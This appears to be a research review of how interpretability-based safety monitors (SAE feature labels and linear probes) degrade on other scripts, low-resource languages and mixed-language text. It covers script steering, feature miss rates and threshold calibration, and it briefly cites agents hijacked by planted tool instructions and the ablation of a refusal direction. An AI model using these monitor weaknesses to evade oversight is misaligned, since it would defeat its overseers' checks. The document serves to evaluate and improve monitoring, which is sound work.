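A language model has to produce text in some script, so its last layers need to represent which one. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic with romanized versions of the same sentences, using two Llama and two Aya models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The average activations for the two scripts became less similar in later layers. In the Llama models, probes could barely distinguish the scripts in early layers but did so almost perfectly in later ones.

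The low early accuracy is surprising, because the two versions start as different tokens. In the Aya models, probes could identify the script in most layers, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Shim and colleagues found a direction for script in every layer of the part of a speech model that writes text. Information about the script may therefore be present throughout a model, even if it is most prominent in the layers near the end.

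Models represent script and meaning separately enough that researchers can change the script and mostly keep the meaning. Gurgurov and colleagues subtracted the average activation for one script from the average for the other, and added a fraction of the difference to every layer as the model wrote. When asked in Devanagari about managing one's time, the model then gave a sensible Hindi answer in Latin letters. A difference calculated from Hindi and Arabic also made the model use Latin letters for several other languages. The results were less predictable when the researchers steered the model away from Latin letters. Polish sometimes drifted toward Cyrillic, and Indonesian toward Thai script.

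They then looked for the components responsible. An attention head is a part of a layer that passes information between tokens. Llama-3.1-8B normally answers romanized Hindi in Latin letters. When the researchers replaced the activations of five heads, mostly in late layers, with those from a Devanagari version of the prompt, the model answered all 70 test prompts in Devanagari. Doing the same with five random heads had no effect. The reverse change produced Latin output on 77 percent of prompts, and Latin output seemed to depend on small contributions from many heads.

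Models also sometimes form a romanized version of a word internally before writing it in another script. Saji and colleagues took activations from a model's earlier layers and turned them directly into next-token predictions, a step the model normally performs only after its last layer. When Llama-2-7B translated "door" into Hindi, pieces of the romanized word *darwaza* appeared in the predictions from layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari letters did. The researchers found this pattern in six of the seven languages they measured, all except Chinese.

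In most languages, romanized pieces appeared in at most about 1 percent of cases at the first token of a word and 20 percent at the last. Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar effect when models transliterated words. These experiments concern how a model writes, so they don't show that it converts a Devanagari prompt into Latin letters to understand it.

In most of the studies, a model's representations of different scripts differ most near the output. In Karne's later study, the overlap between the Serbian scripts stayed high until it dropped sharply in the final layers. In the smallest Llama model, Verma and colleagues found the most neuron overlap in the middle layers, although SAE feature overlap was low throughout. A monitor that uses middle layers is therefore less likely to depend on the script than one that uses the last few layers.

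### What this means for a monitor

For a linear probe, a difference between scripts can be large but harmless. Suppose that a change of script adds the same vector v to every activation. The probe's score becomes

w · (h + v) + b = (w · h + b) + w · v

so every score changes by w · v. If w · v is zero, nothing happens. The probe in the earlier example had weights (2, −1) and gave the activation (0.9, 0.3) a score of 1.0. Adding (0.3, 0.6) moves the activation to (1.2, 0.9), but the score is 2.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.0 again. If w · v is not zero, the probe still ranks texts in the same order and needs only a new threshold.

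Real changes of script are more complicated, because they also switch some features on or off depending on the sentence. Still, the calculation shows why a probe for harmful content may still work even if another probe can identify the script perfectly. The low overlap that Verma and colleagues found doesn't prove that the harmful-content probe will fail either. They suggest that script-specific units may help explain why models sometimes respond differently to unsafe requests in another language or script, but they didn't test this.

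Monitor developers may reasonably assume that a large model represents much of a sentence's meaning similarly in two scripts if it has learned both well. The best evidence for this comes from Serbian. The assumption is much weaker for a small model, or for a romanized language that the model can barely translate.

Even in the best case, the developer can't assume that a given feature will survive a change of script. Karne's overlap of 0.65 in the largest model means that about 79 percent of a sentence's active features also fire in the other script, if both scripts activate the same number of features. If the losses were random, a monitor that relied on one feature would miss about one in five of the texts it caught in the original script. A monitor that raised an alarm when any of three suitable features fired would miss only about 1 percent, because 0.21³ is roughly 0.01. But the losses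 are unlikely to be independent, since a sentence the model handles poorly may lose all three. A surviving feature could also fire too weakly to reach the monitor's threshold.

These experiments mostly used ordinary sentences about subjects such as news, travel and daily life, and none measured whether features for deception or violence stay the same when the script changes. They also changed the script of whole words or sentences, so their results may not apply to a word with one homoglyph, which is unlike the model's training text in either script.

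## Do the labels on features hold in other scripts?

A feature label such as "violent content" implies that the feature responds to violence in any language or script. In June 2026, Karne tested this on everyday subjects. Features that fired on a sentence in both English and Russian often failed to fire on the same sentence in Serbian, especially when it was written in Cyrillic.

### How features get their labels

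*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure for labelling features. The researchers ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave a second model 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked, and it wrote a brief description of the pattern it found. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

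The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were concise and specific but often didn't fit weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activations produced labels that covered more cases, though some were too broad to be useful.

Karne used labels from Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes one of the site's labeling methods, which combines a feature's strongest activations with the words it makes the model more likely to write next. This method gave the label "cities" to a feature that an older method had described as a mixture of locations, political words and code. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, the labeling model receives only 24 tokens around each strong activation. Lin acknowledges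 that automatic labels are often inaccurate.

Since people can't check so many labels by hand, another language model usually scores them. There are three common tests:

- In simulation, the model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature fires at each token. The score is the correlation with the real strengths.
- In detection, it predicts which passages activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activated the feature.

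Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing correlated best with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant in which a model sorts 50 documents by how strongly they should activate a feature.

A good score shows only that a label fits the kind of text it was tested on. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". Few randomly chosen passages contain "2001", so the label would probably get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

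A label that fails in a rare script can get a good score for the same reason. Karne cites estimates that Serbian accounts for 0.2 to 0.27 percent of web pages and that 30 percent of Serbian text online is Cyrillic. At those rates, a random sample of 100 web pages would have about a 7 percent chance of including any Serbian Cyrillic, and that page would probably not be about the label's subject.

### Labels are imperfect even in English

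Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the highest-scoring labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The neurons fired on only 64 percent of the texts that fitted their labels, and the labels fitted only 50 percent of the texts the neurons fired on. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

SAE features seem to be more reliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated a feature. Of 1,347 features whose automatic labels scored well on a test, 82 (6 percent) fired on half or fewer of the new passages. Human raters found the passages that failed to activate a feature almost as similar to the originals as genuine examples were. One known cause is absorption, as when a feature for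 mathematics doesn't fire on algebra because a narrower algebra feature fires instead.

Other studies have found problems with the labels themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 cases in which a model seemed to describe a feature wrongly. It attributed 43.5 percent of these cases to poor automatic labels, which had served as the correct answers.

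Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, studied features that respond mainly to one language. Predictions based on the labels that a feature would fire were correct 85 percent of the time, but they covered only 64 percent of actual activations. The researchers attribute the missed activations to labels that mainly describe the strongest examples, which come from one or a few languages. These labels were therefore too narrow, unlike the overly broad ones Karne looked for.

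### Feature overlap in 300 sentences

Karne's second study was much larger and more careful than the first. It used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about 100 each from news, children's books and travel guides. The collection provided English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions, and a program converted the Serbian to Latin letters. For each version of each sentence, Karne added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts.

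Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Two native speakers of each language then checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96 percent of the English paraphrases, 91 percent of the Russian and 71 percent of the Serbian, and corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words.

Karne first used Jaccard overlap to compare all SAE features active at the last token of each text. The results below are averages over all layers of Gemma-3-27B.

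| Difference between the texts | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script only | Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| Wording only | English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language only | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Everything except meaning | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Everything | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

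If both texts activate the same number of features, an overlap of 0.73 means that about 84 percent of the features active in one script are also active in the other. The overlap of 0.39 means that 56 percent are shared when only the meaning stays the same, compared with 23 percent for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore seem to respond to meaning, as they must if labels that describe a sentence's subject are correct. But the averages don't show whether a particular feature is reliable.

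### How often labeled features fail to fire

To test individual features, Karne selected those that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. A language model then removed features whose labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language instead of a subject. The miss rate for each version of the sentences is

miss rate = (feature–sentence pairs in which the feature does not fire) / (all selected pairs)

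At layer 53, there were 1,392 pairs. The features failed to fire on the Serbian Latin version in about 357 of them (25.6 percent) and on the Cyrillic version in about 482 (34.6 percent). Neuronpedia had labels for four layers:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
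| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

Between layers 16 and 53, the miss rate for English paraphrases fell by half, while the rate for Serbian Cyrillic rose by more than half. The later features were therefore not just harder to activate in general. The two Serbian scripts had nearly the same miss rate at layer 16, but by layer 53 their rates differed by more than chance could explain (the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between them was 1.23 to 1.48).

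Layer 16's features missed the fewest Cyrillic sentences partly because they were less selective. They fired on about 22 percent of unrelated Cyrillic sentences, compared with 4 percent at layer 53, so layer 16 isn't necessarily the best choice for a monitor.

Karne found the same pattern in two smaller models. At the last layer tested in the 12-billion-parameter model, the miss rates were 27.9 percent for Serbian Latin and 37.3 percent for Cyrillic. In the 1-billion-parameter model they were 49.4 and 58.2 percent, although the features missed only 5.9 percent of English paraphrases. Testing a small model only in English would not reveal this problem.

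### What the misses look like

In one of Karne's examples, a layer-40 feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about the visually impaired Polish skier Maciej Krezel in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The two Serbian versions contain the same words, so a poor translation can't explain the difference. Another feature, labeled "diseases and conditions", missed a sentence about infectious diseases only when it was in Serbian Latin.

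In other examples, the label doesn't fit the sentence in any language. A feature labeled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators who were unsure what some prisoners wanted, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version.

Such cases are common. Karne checked 60 misses by hand, and in 92 percent of them the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples. But the labeled concept was clearly present in only 25 of the missed sentences, partly present in 10 and absent from 25. Karne did this check alone and knew which script the feature had missed.

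The miss rates therefore don't measure how often a feature misses the concept in its label. That rate could be higher or lower, because Karne didn't check the sentences on which the features fired. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is more reliable, since a sentence contains the same concepts in either script.

The results also depended little on the labels. When Karne included features with any kind of label, the ratio between the scripts hardly changed, and it was almost the same with labels from Gemini (1.36 at layer 53) as from Claude (1.35). This matters for auditors who rely on agreement between labelers, for example by using the tool presented in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which compares labels from three models and shows how well each one scores. Claude and Gemini both chose "diseases and conditions" for the feature above, but auditors could not have told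 from this agreement that the feature would miss a sentence in Serbian Latin.

### Is a lack of training data the cause?

Karne suggests that features are less reliable in languages and scripts that are rare in a model's training data. English accounts for about 40 to 45 percent of web pages, Russian for 6 to 7 percent and Serbian for less than 0.3 percent. Average miss rates rise in the same order, from 10.1 percent for English to 15.3 percent for Russian, 22.2 percent for Serbian Latin and 26.1 percent for Serbian Cyrillic.

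However, Karne's selection of features would tend to lower the rates for English and Russian in any case. A feature that fires on an English sentence will probably also fire on its paraphrase, so the gap between English and Serbian is likely to be exaggerated. The Serbian rates may also be too low, because the selection excluded features that fired in English but not in Russian, and these would probably have done even worse in Serbian. An auditor who picks features by their labels could easily choose one of these excluded features.

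The selection used neither Serbian script, so the difference between them is the best evidence for the training-data explanation. That explanation still depends on Cyrillic being the rarer script for Serbian in the training data. The estimate that 70 percent of Serbian text online is in Latin letters comes from a 2016 panel debate, while Karne's first paper described the two scripts as about equally common in everyday life. Both could be true, but neither study measured how much of each script was in Gemma's training data.

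Tokenization could also contribute. Serbian Cyrillic needed 2.26 tokens per word, compared with 1.98 for Serbian Latin. The difference in token counts explained only about 3 percent of the variation in feature overlap between the scripts, but Karne didn't report a similar test for the misses in later layers.

Even if rarity is the cause, the failure may come from the SAE rather than the model. If the model represents a concept slightly more weakly in Cyrillic, the concept could fall below a feature's threshold, although a probe might still detect it.

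### Other limits of the study

Russian and Serbian are related, so the results may not apply to less similar languages. Karne also tested no features for safety-related concepts. In every group of everyday topics, features missed Cyrillic text 1.14 to 1.23 times as often as Latin text, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to one subject. But a concept like deception is more abstract than "airport" or "mice", so its features may behave differently.

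Karne also checked features only at the last token. A feature for athletes might fire at the word "skier" but not at the period that ends the sentence. A monitor that checked every token would detect it, so its miss rate could be much lower.

Finally, a different feature may fire when the expected one doesn't. Karne suggests that a more general feature could fire instead in a less familiar script. Kim and colleagues describe a related problem called incoherent splitting, in which two features share one concept with no clear boundary between them. If two features shared the concept "violent content" in this way, one might fire on the Latin version of a message and the other on the Cyrillic version.

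### What an auditor could miss

Suppose a feature for violent content had the same miss rates as the everyday features at layer 53. It would miss 73 of 1,000 reworded English messages about violence, and 346 if the same 1,000 messages were in Serbian Cyrillic. An auditor who used the feature to compare the two groups would conclude that violent content was 29 percent less common in the Cyrillic messages, although the amount was the same.

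If three such features failed independently, all three would miss only about 41 of the 1,000 messages. But suppose the model represents 200 messages too poorly for any of the features to fire. Each feature then misses 146 of the other 800, and all three miss about 5 of those. In total, all three miss about 205 messages, five times as many as the auditor would expect if the failures were independent.

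Using more features also causes more false alarms. At layer 53, a feature fired on about 4 percent of unrelated Cyrillic sentences. If three such features fired independently, a rule that raised an alarm whenever any of them fired would flag about 11 percent of those sentences. The auditor could raise the thresholds to reduce this, but the features would then miss more of the violent messages.

Choosing features with similar labels may help less than it seems. Huang and colleagues trained probes on neurons with similar labels, and using 16 neurons instead of one raised the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, from 0.60 to 0.73. But a probe trained on 16 random neurons scored 0.69, so most of the improvement could have come from using more neurons, whatever their labels.

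### A feature's misses are not a monitor's misses

Most practical monitors would not rely on a single feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks. A single SAE feature could not separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even in the training set, but a combination of about 20 could. Ordinary linear probes, which use the whole activation instead of SAE features, were nearly perfect even on new kinds of jailbreak.

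A monitor that combines features can tolerate some misses. For example, a monitor might have 20 features and raise an alarm when at least 8 fire. A clearly harmful English message might activate 15. If each of these has a 34.6 percent chance of not firing in Cyrillic, about 10 will still fire and the monitor will catch the message. A less obvious message that activates 10 features in English would activate only 6 or 7 in Cyrillic and usually go undetected. The monitor's miss rate therefore depends on how many messages are close to its threshold and on how often each feature fails.

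A monitor can also be less reliable than the features it uses. Karne counted a feature as active if it fired at all, but a monitor may require a stronger signal. In a check at layer 31, about 12 percent of active features were within 10 percent of the minimum strength needed to fire.

Karne's miss rates say even less about a linear probe, which doesn't use the SAE's thresholds or labels.

### Proposed remedies

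Karne suggests two changes to how researchers label features, but has not tested either. They could choose a feature's strongest examples from several languages, so that the labeling model has evidence of where the feature works. They could also run equivalent sentences in different languages and scripts through the model and flag features that fire on only some of them. Karne has published the 300 sentences, which would be enough to start such checks on everyday subjects but not on safety concepts.

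The second suggestion seems more useful for an auditor, because equivalent sentences directly test whether a feature fires in a given script. Strong examples from several languages would show where the feature fires, but they could leave out a script in which it doesn't.

A newer labeling method uses natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into written descriptions. Neuronpedia found that they can also label SAE features, sometimes reasonably well. Karne warns that these descriptions, too, may be accurate for the inputs they came from but fail on others.

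Better labels would help an auditor avoid unreliable features, but they wouldn't make a feature fire more often in Cyrillic. That would require changes to the SAE, the model or the monitor.

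## Do probes trained mostly on English work in other languages and mixed text?

Probes trained on English often score most harmful requests in other languages higher than most harmless ones. But the harmful requests tend to score lower than they do in English, so a threshold chosen on English text misses many of them. A new threshold can correct for this. In languages with little training data, probes may also rank requests less accurately, which a new threshold can't fix, and researchers disagree about how serious this problem is.

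### Ranking and threshold

Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests in English the scores 5, 6, 7 and 8, and four harmless ones the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4. A threshold of 4.5 separates them perfectly. In another language, the scores could change in at least two ways:

| Situation | Harmful | Harmless | AUROC | Caught at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
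| All scores fall by 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Only harmful scores fall by 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.875 | 2 of 4 |

In the last row, the harmful request scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs and ties in 2. Each tie counts as half a pair, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

The monitor misses half of the harmful requests in both cases. If all scores fall together, a threshold of 2.5 separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. If only the harmful scores fall, that threshold also flags two of the four harmless requests, and no other threshold separates the groups. AUROC reflects the overlap between the groups but doesn't show that the threshold is outdated.

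A probe with a good AUROC can be useless at a chosen threshold, even when the language stays the same. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on an AI agent that had received planted instructions through its software tools. One probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.922 whether the agent would follow them. At a threshold chosen beforehand to limit false alarms to 5 percent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. This is partly because each case consisted of ten attempts, any of which could cause a false alarm, while the AUROC compared single attempts. Two other monitors raised false alarms in 18.7 and 20.0 percent of cases, although their thresholds were meant to allow only 10 percent.

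### Harmful requests in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) ran the largest study of this problem, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They used Google Translate to extend PolyRefuse, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, to 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1 percent of the archive, the seven medium-resource languages each make up between 0.1 and 1 percent, and the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1 percent.

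Three chat models refused far fewer harmful requests in the low-resource languages:

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The models refused only about 10 percent of harmless requests in the low-resource languages on average, but there were exceptions. In Yoruba, for example, Qwen refused 43.5 percent of harmful requests and 39.8 percent of harmless ones, so its refusals had little to do with harm. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which replies were refusals. It agreed with human judgments on 92.5 percent of a sample of 600, and most of its errors were answers it counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably somewhat lower.

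A model might answer a harmful request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but fails to act on this. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction for each model. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts (μ_H) and harmless prompts (μ_N) at the last token, using only the ten high-resource languages. The direction v and the score s of a new prompt with activation h are

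v = (μ_H − μ_N) / |μ_H − μ_N|

s = h · v

This simple linear probe was trained on data that included Russian, Chinese and Japanese as well as English and other European languages, so it had a better chance of working in other languages than a probe trained only on English.

The score separated harmful from harmless prompts well above chance in every language, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most. The AUROC often stayed high where the models rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower on average in the low-resource languages. The real data therefore seem to show both changes from the example above, with lower scores and some overlap between the groups.

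The direction also affects whether the models refuse. When the researchers removed it from the activations in a suitable middle layer, Qwen refused almost no harmful requests in high-resource languages, and the other two models refused fewer than 15 percent. Adding it made Qwen refuse more harmful requests in low-resource languages, but the researchers had to add more of it than in high-resource languages. This fits the idea that low scores are one reason the models fail to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages.

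### How much a few examples help

Aziz and colleagues next adjusted the threshold for each low-resource language, choosing the value that gave the best F1 score on a few harmful and harmless examples in that language. One or two examples of each kind were often enough to improve detection, especially in Qwen and Llama, whose original thresholds were a poor fit. With so few examples, moving only the threshold usually worked better than calculating a new direction for the language.

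They also built a classifier that combined ten directions from the high-resource languages, and trained it further on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the classifier flagged a prompt, the system added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations to encourage a refusal, and otherwise it removed the direction. The average refusal rate in low-resource languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent for harmful requests, and from 9.9 to 12.7 percent for harmless ones.

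A monitor only has to flag a request, whatever the model then does with it. For this purpose, the useful figure is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier missed:

| Model | Missed by the classifier | Flagged, but the model still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.4% | 25.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2% | 26.2% |

In Qwen, the classifier was considerably better than one would expect from the refusal rate. In Llama, it missed nearly a third of harmful prompts even after training on examples in the same language. These thresholds were also set to balance misses against false alarms, and a monitor allowed to flag only 1 percent of harmless messages would probably miss more.

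A strict limit on false alarms also takes more than a few examples to check. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. The real false positive rate will exceed a chosen limit α only if all m examples happen to come from the lowest-scoring 1 − α of harmless messages. The probability of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep it at 5 percent or less, the developer needs

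m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

Gao gives this formula and calculates that a 5 percent limit on the false positive rate requires 59 independent examples, and a 1 percent limit requires 299. With only 32 examples, there is a 72 percent chance that the real false positive rate is above 1 percent. A few examples can move a badly placed threshold in the right direction, but they can't establish that the false positive rate is low.

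Developers who lack examples in one language may be able to use examples from another. In Gemma, a classifier adjusted on one low-resource language had an average F1 score of 0.908 on the others, almost the same as its 0.912 on the original language. The gap was wider in Qwen (0.792 versus 0.843) and much wider in Llama (0.628 versus 0.804).

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training chat models. They differ from the harmful prompts in subject and style, so a probe could separate the two groups without representing harm well. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) argues that this makes probes look more reliable in other languages than they are.

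For a harder test they used *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of prompts written to find models that refuse too much. It contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as how to "kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as how to "kill a person". A probe that reacts only to the word "kill" can't tell these two questions apart.

Balani and Panda trained probes on English prompts only and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In the easy test, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. In the hard test, both came from XSTest. The results are AUROCs for two models:

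| Language | Script | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | Latin | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | Latin | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
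| Hindi | Devanagari | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Swahili | Latin | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Telugu | Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Amharic | Ge'ez | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On the easy test, the probes did well in almost every language. On the hard test, they did much worse in the three low-resource languages. Their performance in Amharic was so close to chance that changing the threshold would not make them useful. For Qwen, the 95 percent confidence interval in Amharic was 0.496 to 0.601, which includes chance.

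Balani and Panda also checked whether prompt length or translation quality could explain their results. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy test and 0.534 on the hard one, so length is less useful as a shortcut on the hard test. To check translation quality, they translated the XSTest prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100, but Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so this measure of translation quality can't explain the difference.

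Tokenization is harder to rule out. Qwen's tokenizer produced 8.19 tokens per English word for the Telugu translations, but only 1.07 for Mandarin. After adjusting for chrF, the correlation between a language's resource level and its loss of AUROC was 0.70 in Qwen (p = 0.04). Adjusting for the number of tokens as well reduced it to 0.28, which could easily be due to chance. But the number of tokens isn't the whole explanation, because Hindi needed slightly more tokens than Amharic in Qwen, yet its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

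### Does the hard test show a weaker representation of harm?

Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages. Their results don't establish this, but they are a good reason to distrust easy tests.

Balani and Panda mistakenly describe XSTest's 200 harmful prompts as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues describe these 200 "contrast" prompts as clearly unsafe and the other 250 as safe. In the test suite's code repository, Röttger, Kirk and Vidgen also tell users that models should refuse prompts whose type begins with "contrast_". Balani and Panda still correctly put the 200 contrast prompts in the harmful group and the other 250 in the harmless group, so the mistake probably didn't affect their results.

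More seriously, the easy and hard tests differ in more than their harmless prompts. The harmful prompts also changed, from AdvBench's instructions to XSTest's questions. The researchers trained a separate probe for each test and used the layer that worked best in English, which for Qwen was layer 13 in the easy test and layer 23 in the hard one. Any of these changes could have contributed to the loss in Swahili or Amharic. A cleaner comparison would change only the harmless prompts.

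The hard test was also fairly easy in English, where the AUROC fell by only 0.003 in Qwen. This is probably in part because the probe had trained on XSTest prompts and could learn what distinguishes the dataset's two groups. In a study by Schwarz that Balani and Panda cite, a simpler probe had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.69 on harmful and harmless prompts with closely matched subjects and wording. Monitors may therefore have trouble with such prompts in any language.

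In the other languages, the probes had another advantage because the test prompts were translations of their training prompts. The probes may have classified a French translation correctly partly because its activation was close to that of the English original. The French and Spanish scores may therefore overstate how well the probes would do on new prompts. In Swahili and Amharic, the probes scored low despite the same advantage.

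Machine translation could explain part of those low scores. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 of the harmless prompts around words with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and another 25 around figures of speech, such as killing time at an airport. A literal translation can turn such a prompt into nonsense or into a question about actual killing. The translated prompt would still carry the label "harmless", so a probe that correctly flagged a question about killing would be marked wrong.

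A simple calculation limits how much these 50 prompts could matter. If the probe ranked everything else perfectly but couldn't tell the 50 from harmful prompts, the AUROC would be

(200 × 1 + 50 × 0.5) / 250 = 0.90

If all 50 prompts scored higher than every harmful prompt, the score would be 200/250, or 0.80. Even in this extreme case, it would be slightly above the 0.786 Qwen scored in Swahili and far above the 0.561 in Amharic. Mistranslated wordplay is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although the translation program could also have garbled other prompts.

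The chrF check can easily miss this kind of error. If the program translates "kill time" word for word into Swahili and then back into English the same way, the result matches the original exactly, though a Swahili speaker might have noticed the mistake at once.

Balani and Panda didn't train new probes on the target languages, so their results can't show whether the model barely distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Amharic or distinguishes them clearly but along a different direction.

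Aziz and colleagues' main finding can still be true. The models they tested clearly represented something that separates harmful requests from ordinary instructions in low-resource languages. But Aziz and colleagues did not show that this signal also separates harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording. Their tests with better translations had the same limitation. Gemma's best classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.933 on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts translated by native speakers, but the harmless prompts were again ordinary instructions.

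For a monitor, the difference matters most when people ask innocent questions about drugs, weapons or crime. A threshold low enough to catch most harmful requests in Swahili could also flag many of these questions.

### Text that mixes English with another language

A probe that works in both English and Hindi could still fail on a sentence that mixes them. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on prompts that combined English with other languages, with 100 prompts for each of ten languages, including an English group. They compared a probe trained only on English with one trained on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples in each of the ten languages, and later repeated the experiment with more data.

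| Model | English probe | Ten-language probe | Change | Change in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.488 | 0.483 | −0.005 | +0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.546 | 0.518 | −0.028 | +0.017 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.461 | 0.494 | +0.033 | −0.034 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.516 | 0.491 | −0.025 | −0.019 |
| Average | 0.503 | 0.497 | −0.006 | −0.005 |

All of these AUROCs are close to 0.5, so neither probe did much better than guessing. Retraining made almost no difference on average. For three of the four models, it raised the AUROC in one experiment and lowered it in the other, so the results for individual models are probably mostly noise. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, did no better, with an AUROC of 0.489 before retraining and 0.494 after.

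Something other than the mixing of languages must have caused most of this failure, because the English group scored no better than the rest. The English probe's AUROC there was close to chance, ranging from 0.474 to 0.576 across the four models. By contrast, probes for harmful requests reached at least 0.95 in English in another of Li and colleagues' tests.

The likely cause is a mismatch between what the probes had learned and what they were tested on. They had learned to recognize harmful requests, but the test scored them against labels from the text classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B. Li and colleagues describe these labels only as the "archived code-switching target". If Llama Guard labeled the models' replies instead of the requests, a probe could recognize every harmful request and still score at chance.

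Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a harmful request that Llama refused. A probe for harmful requests scored it 0.998, and a separate probe for unsafe replies scored it 0.069. Both scores were right, because the request was harmful and the reply was safe. If the target was the safety of the reply, training on more languages would not have helped, since the new probe was still learning to recognize harmful requests.

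Unreliable verdicts are a less likely explanation. On a sample of 200 items from the Llama model, Llama Guard and two large language models mostly agreed, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.)

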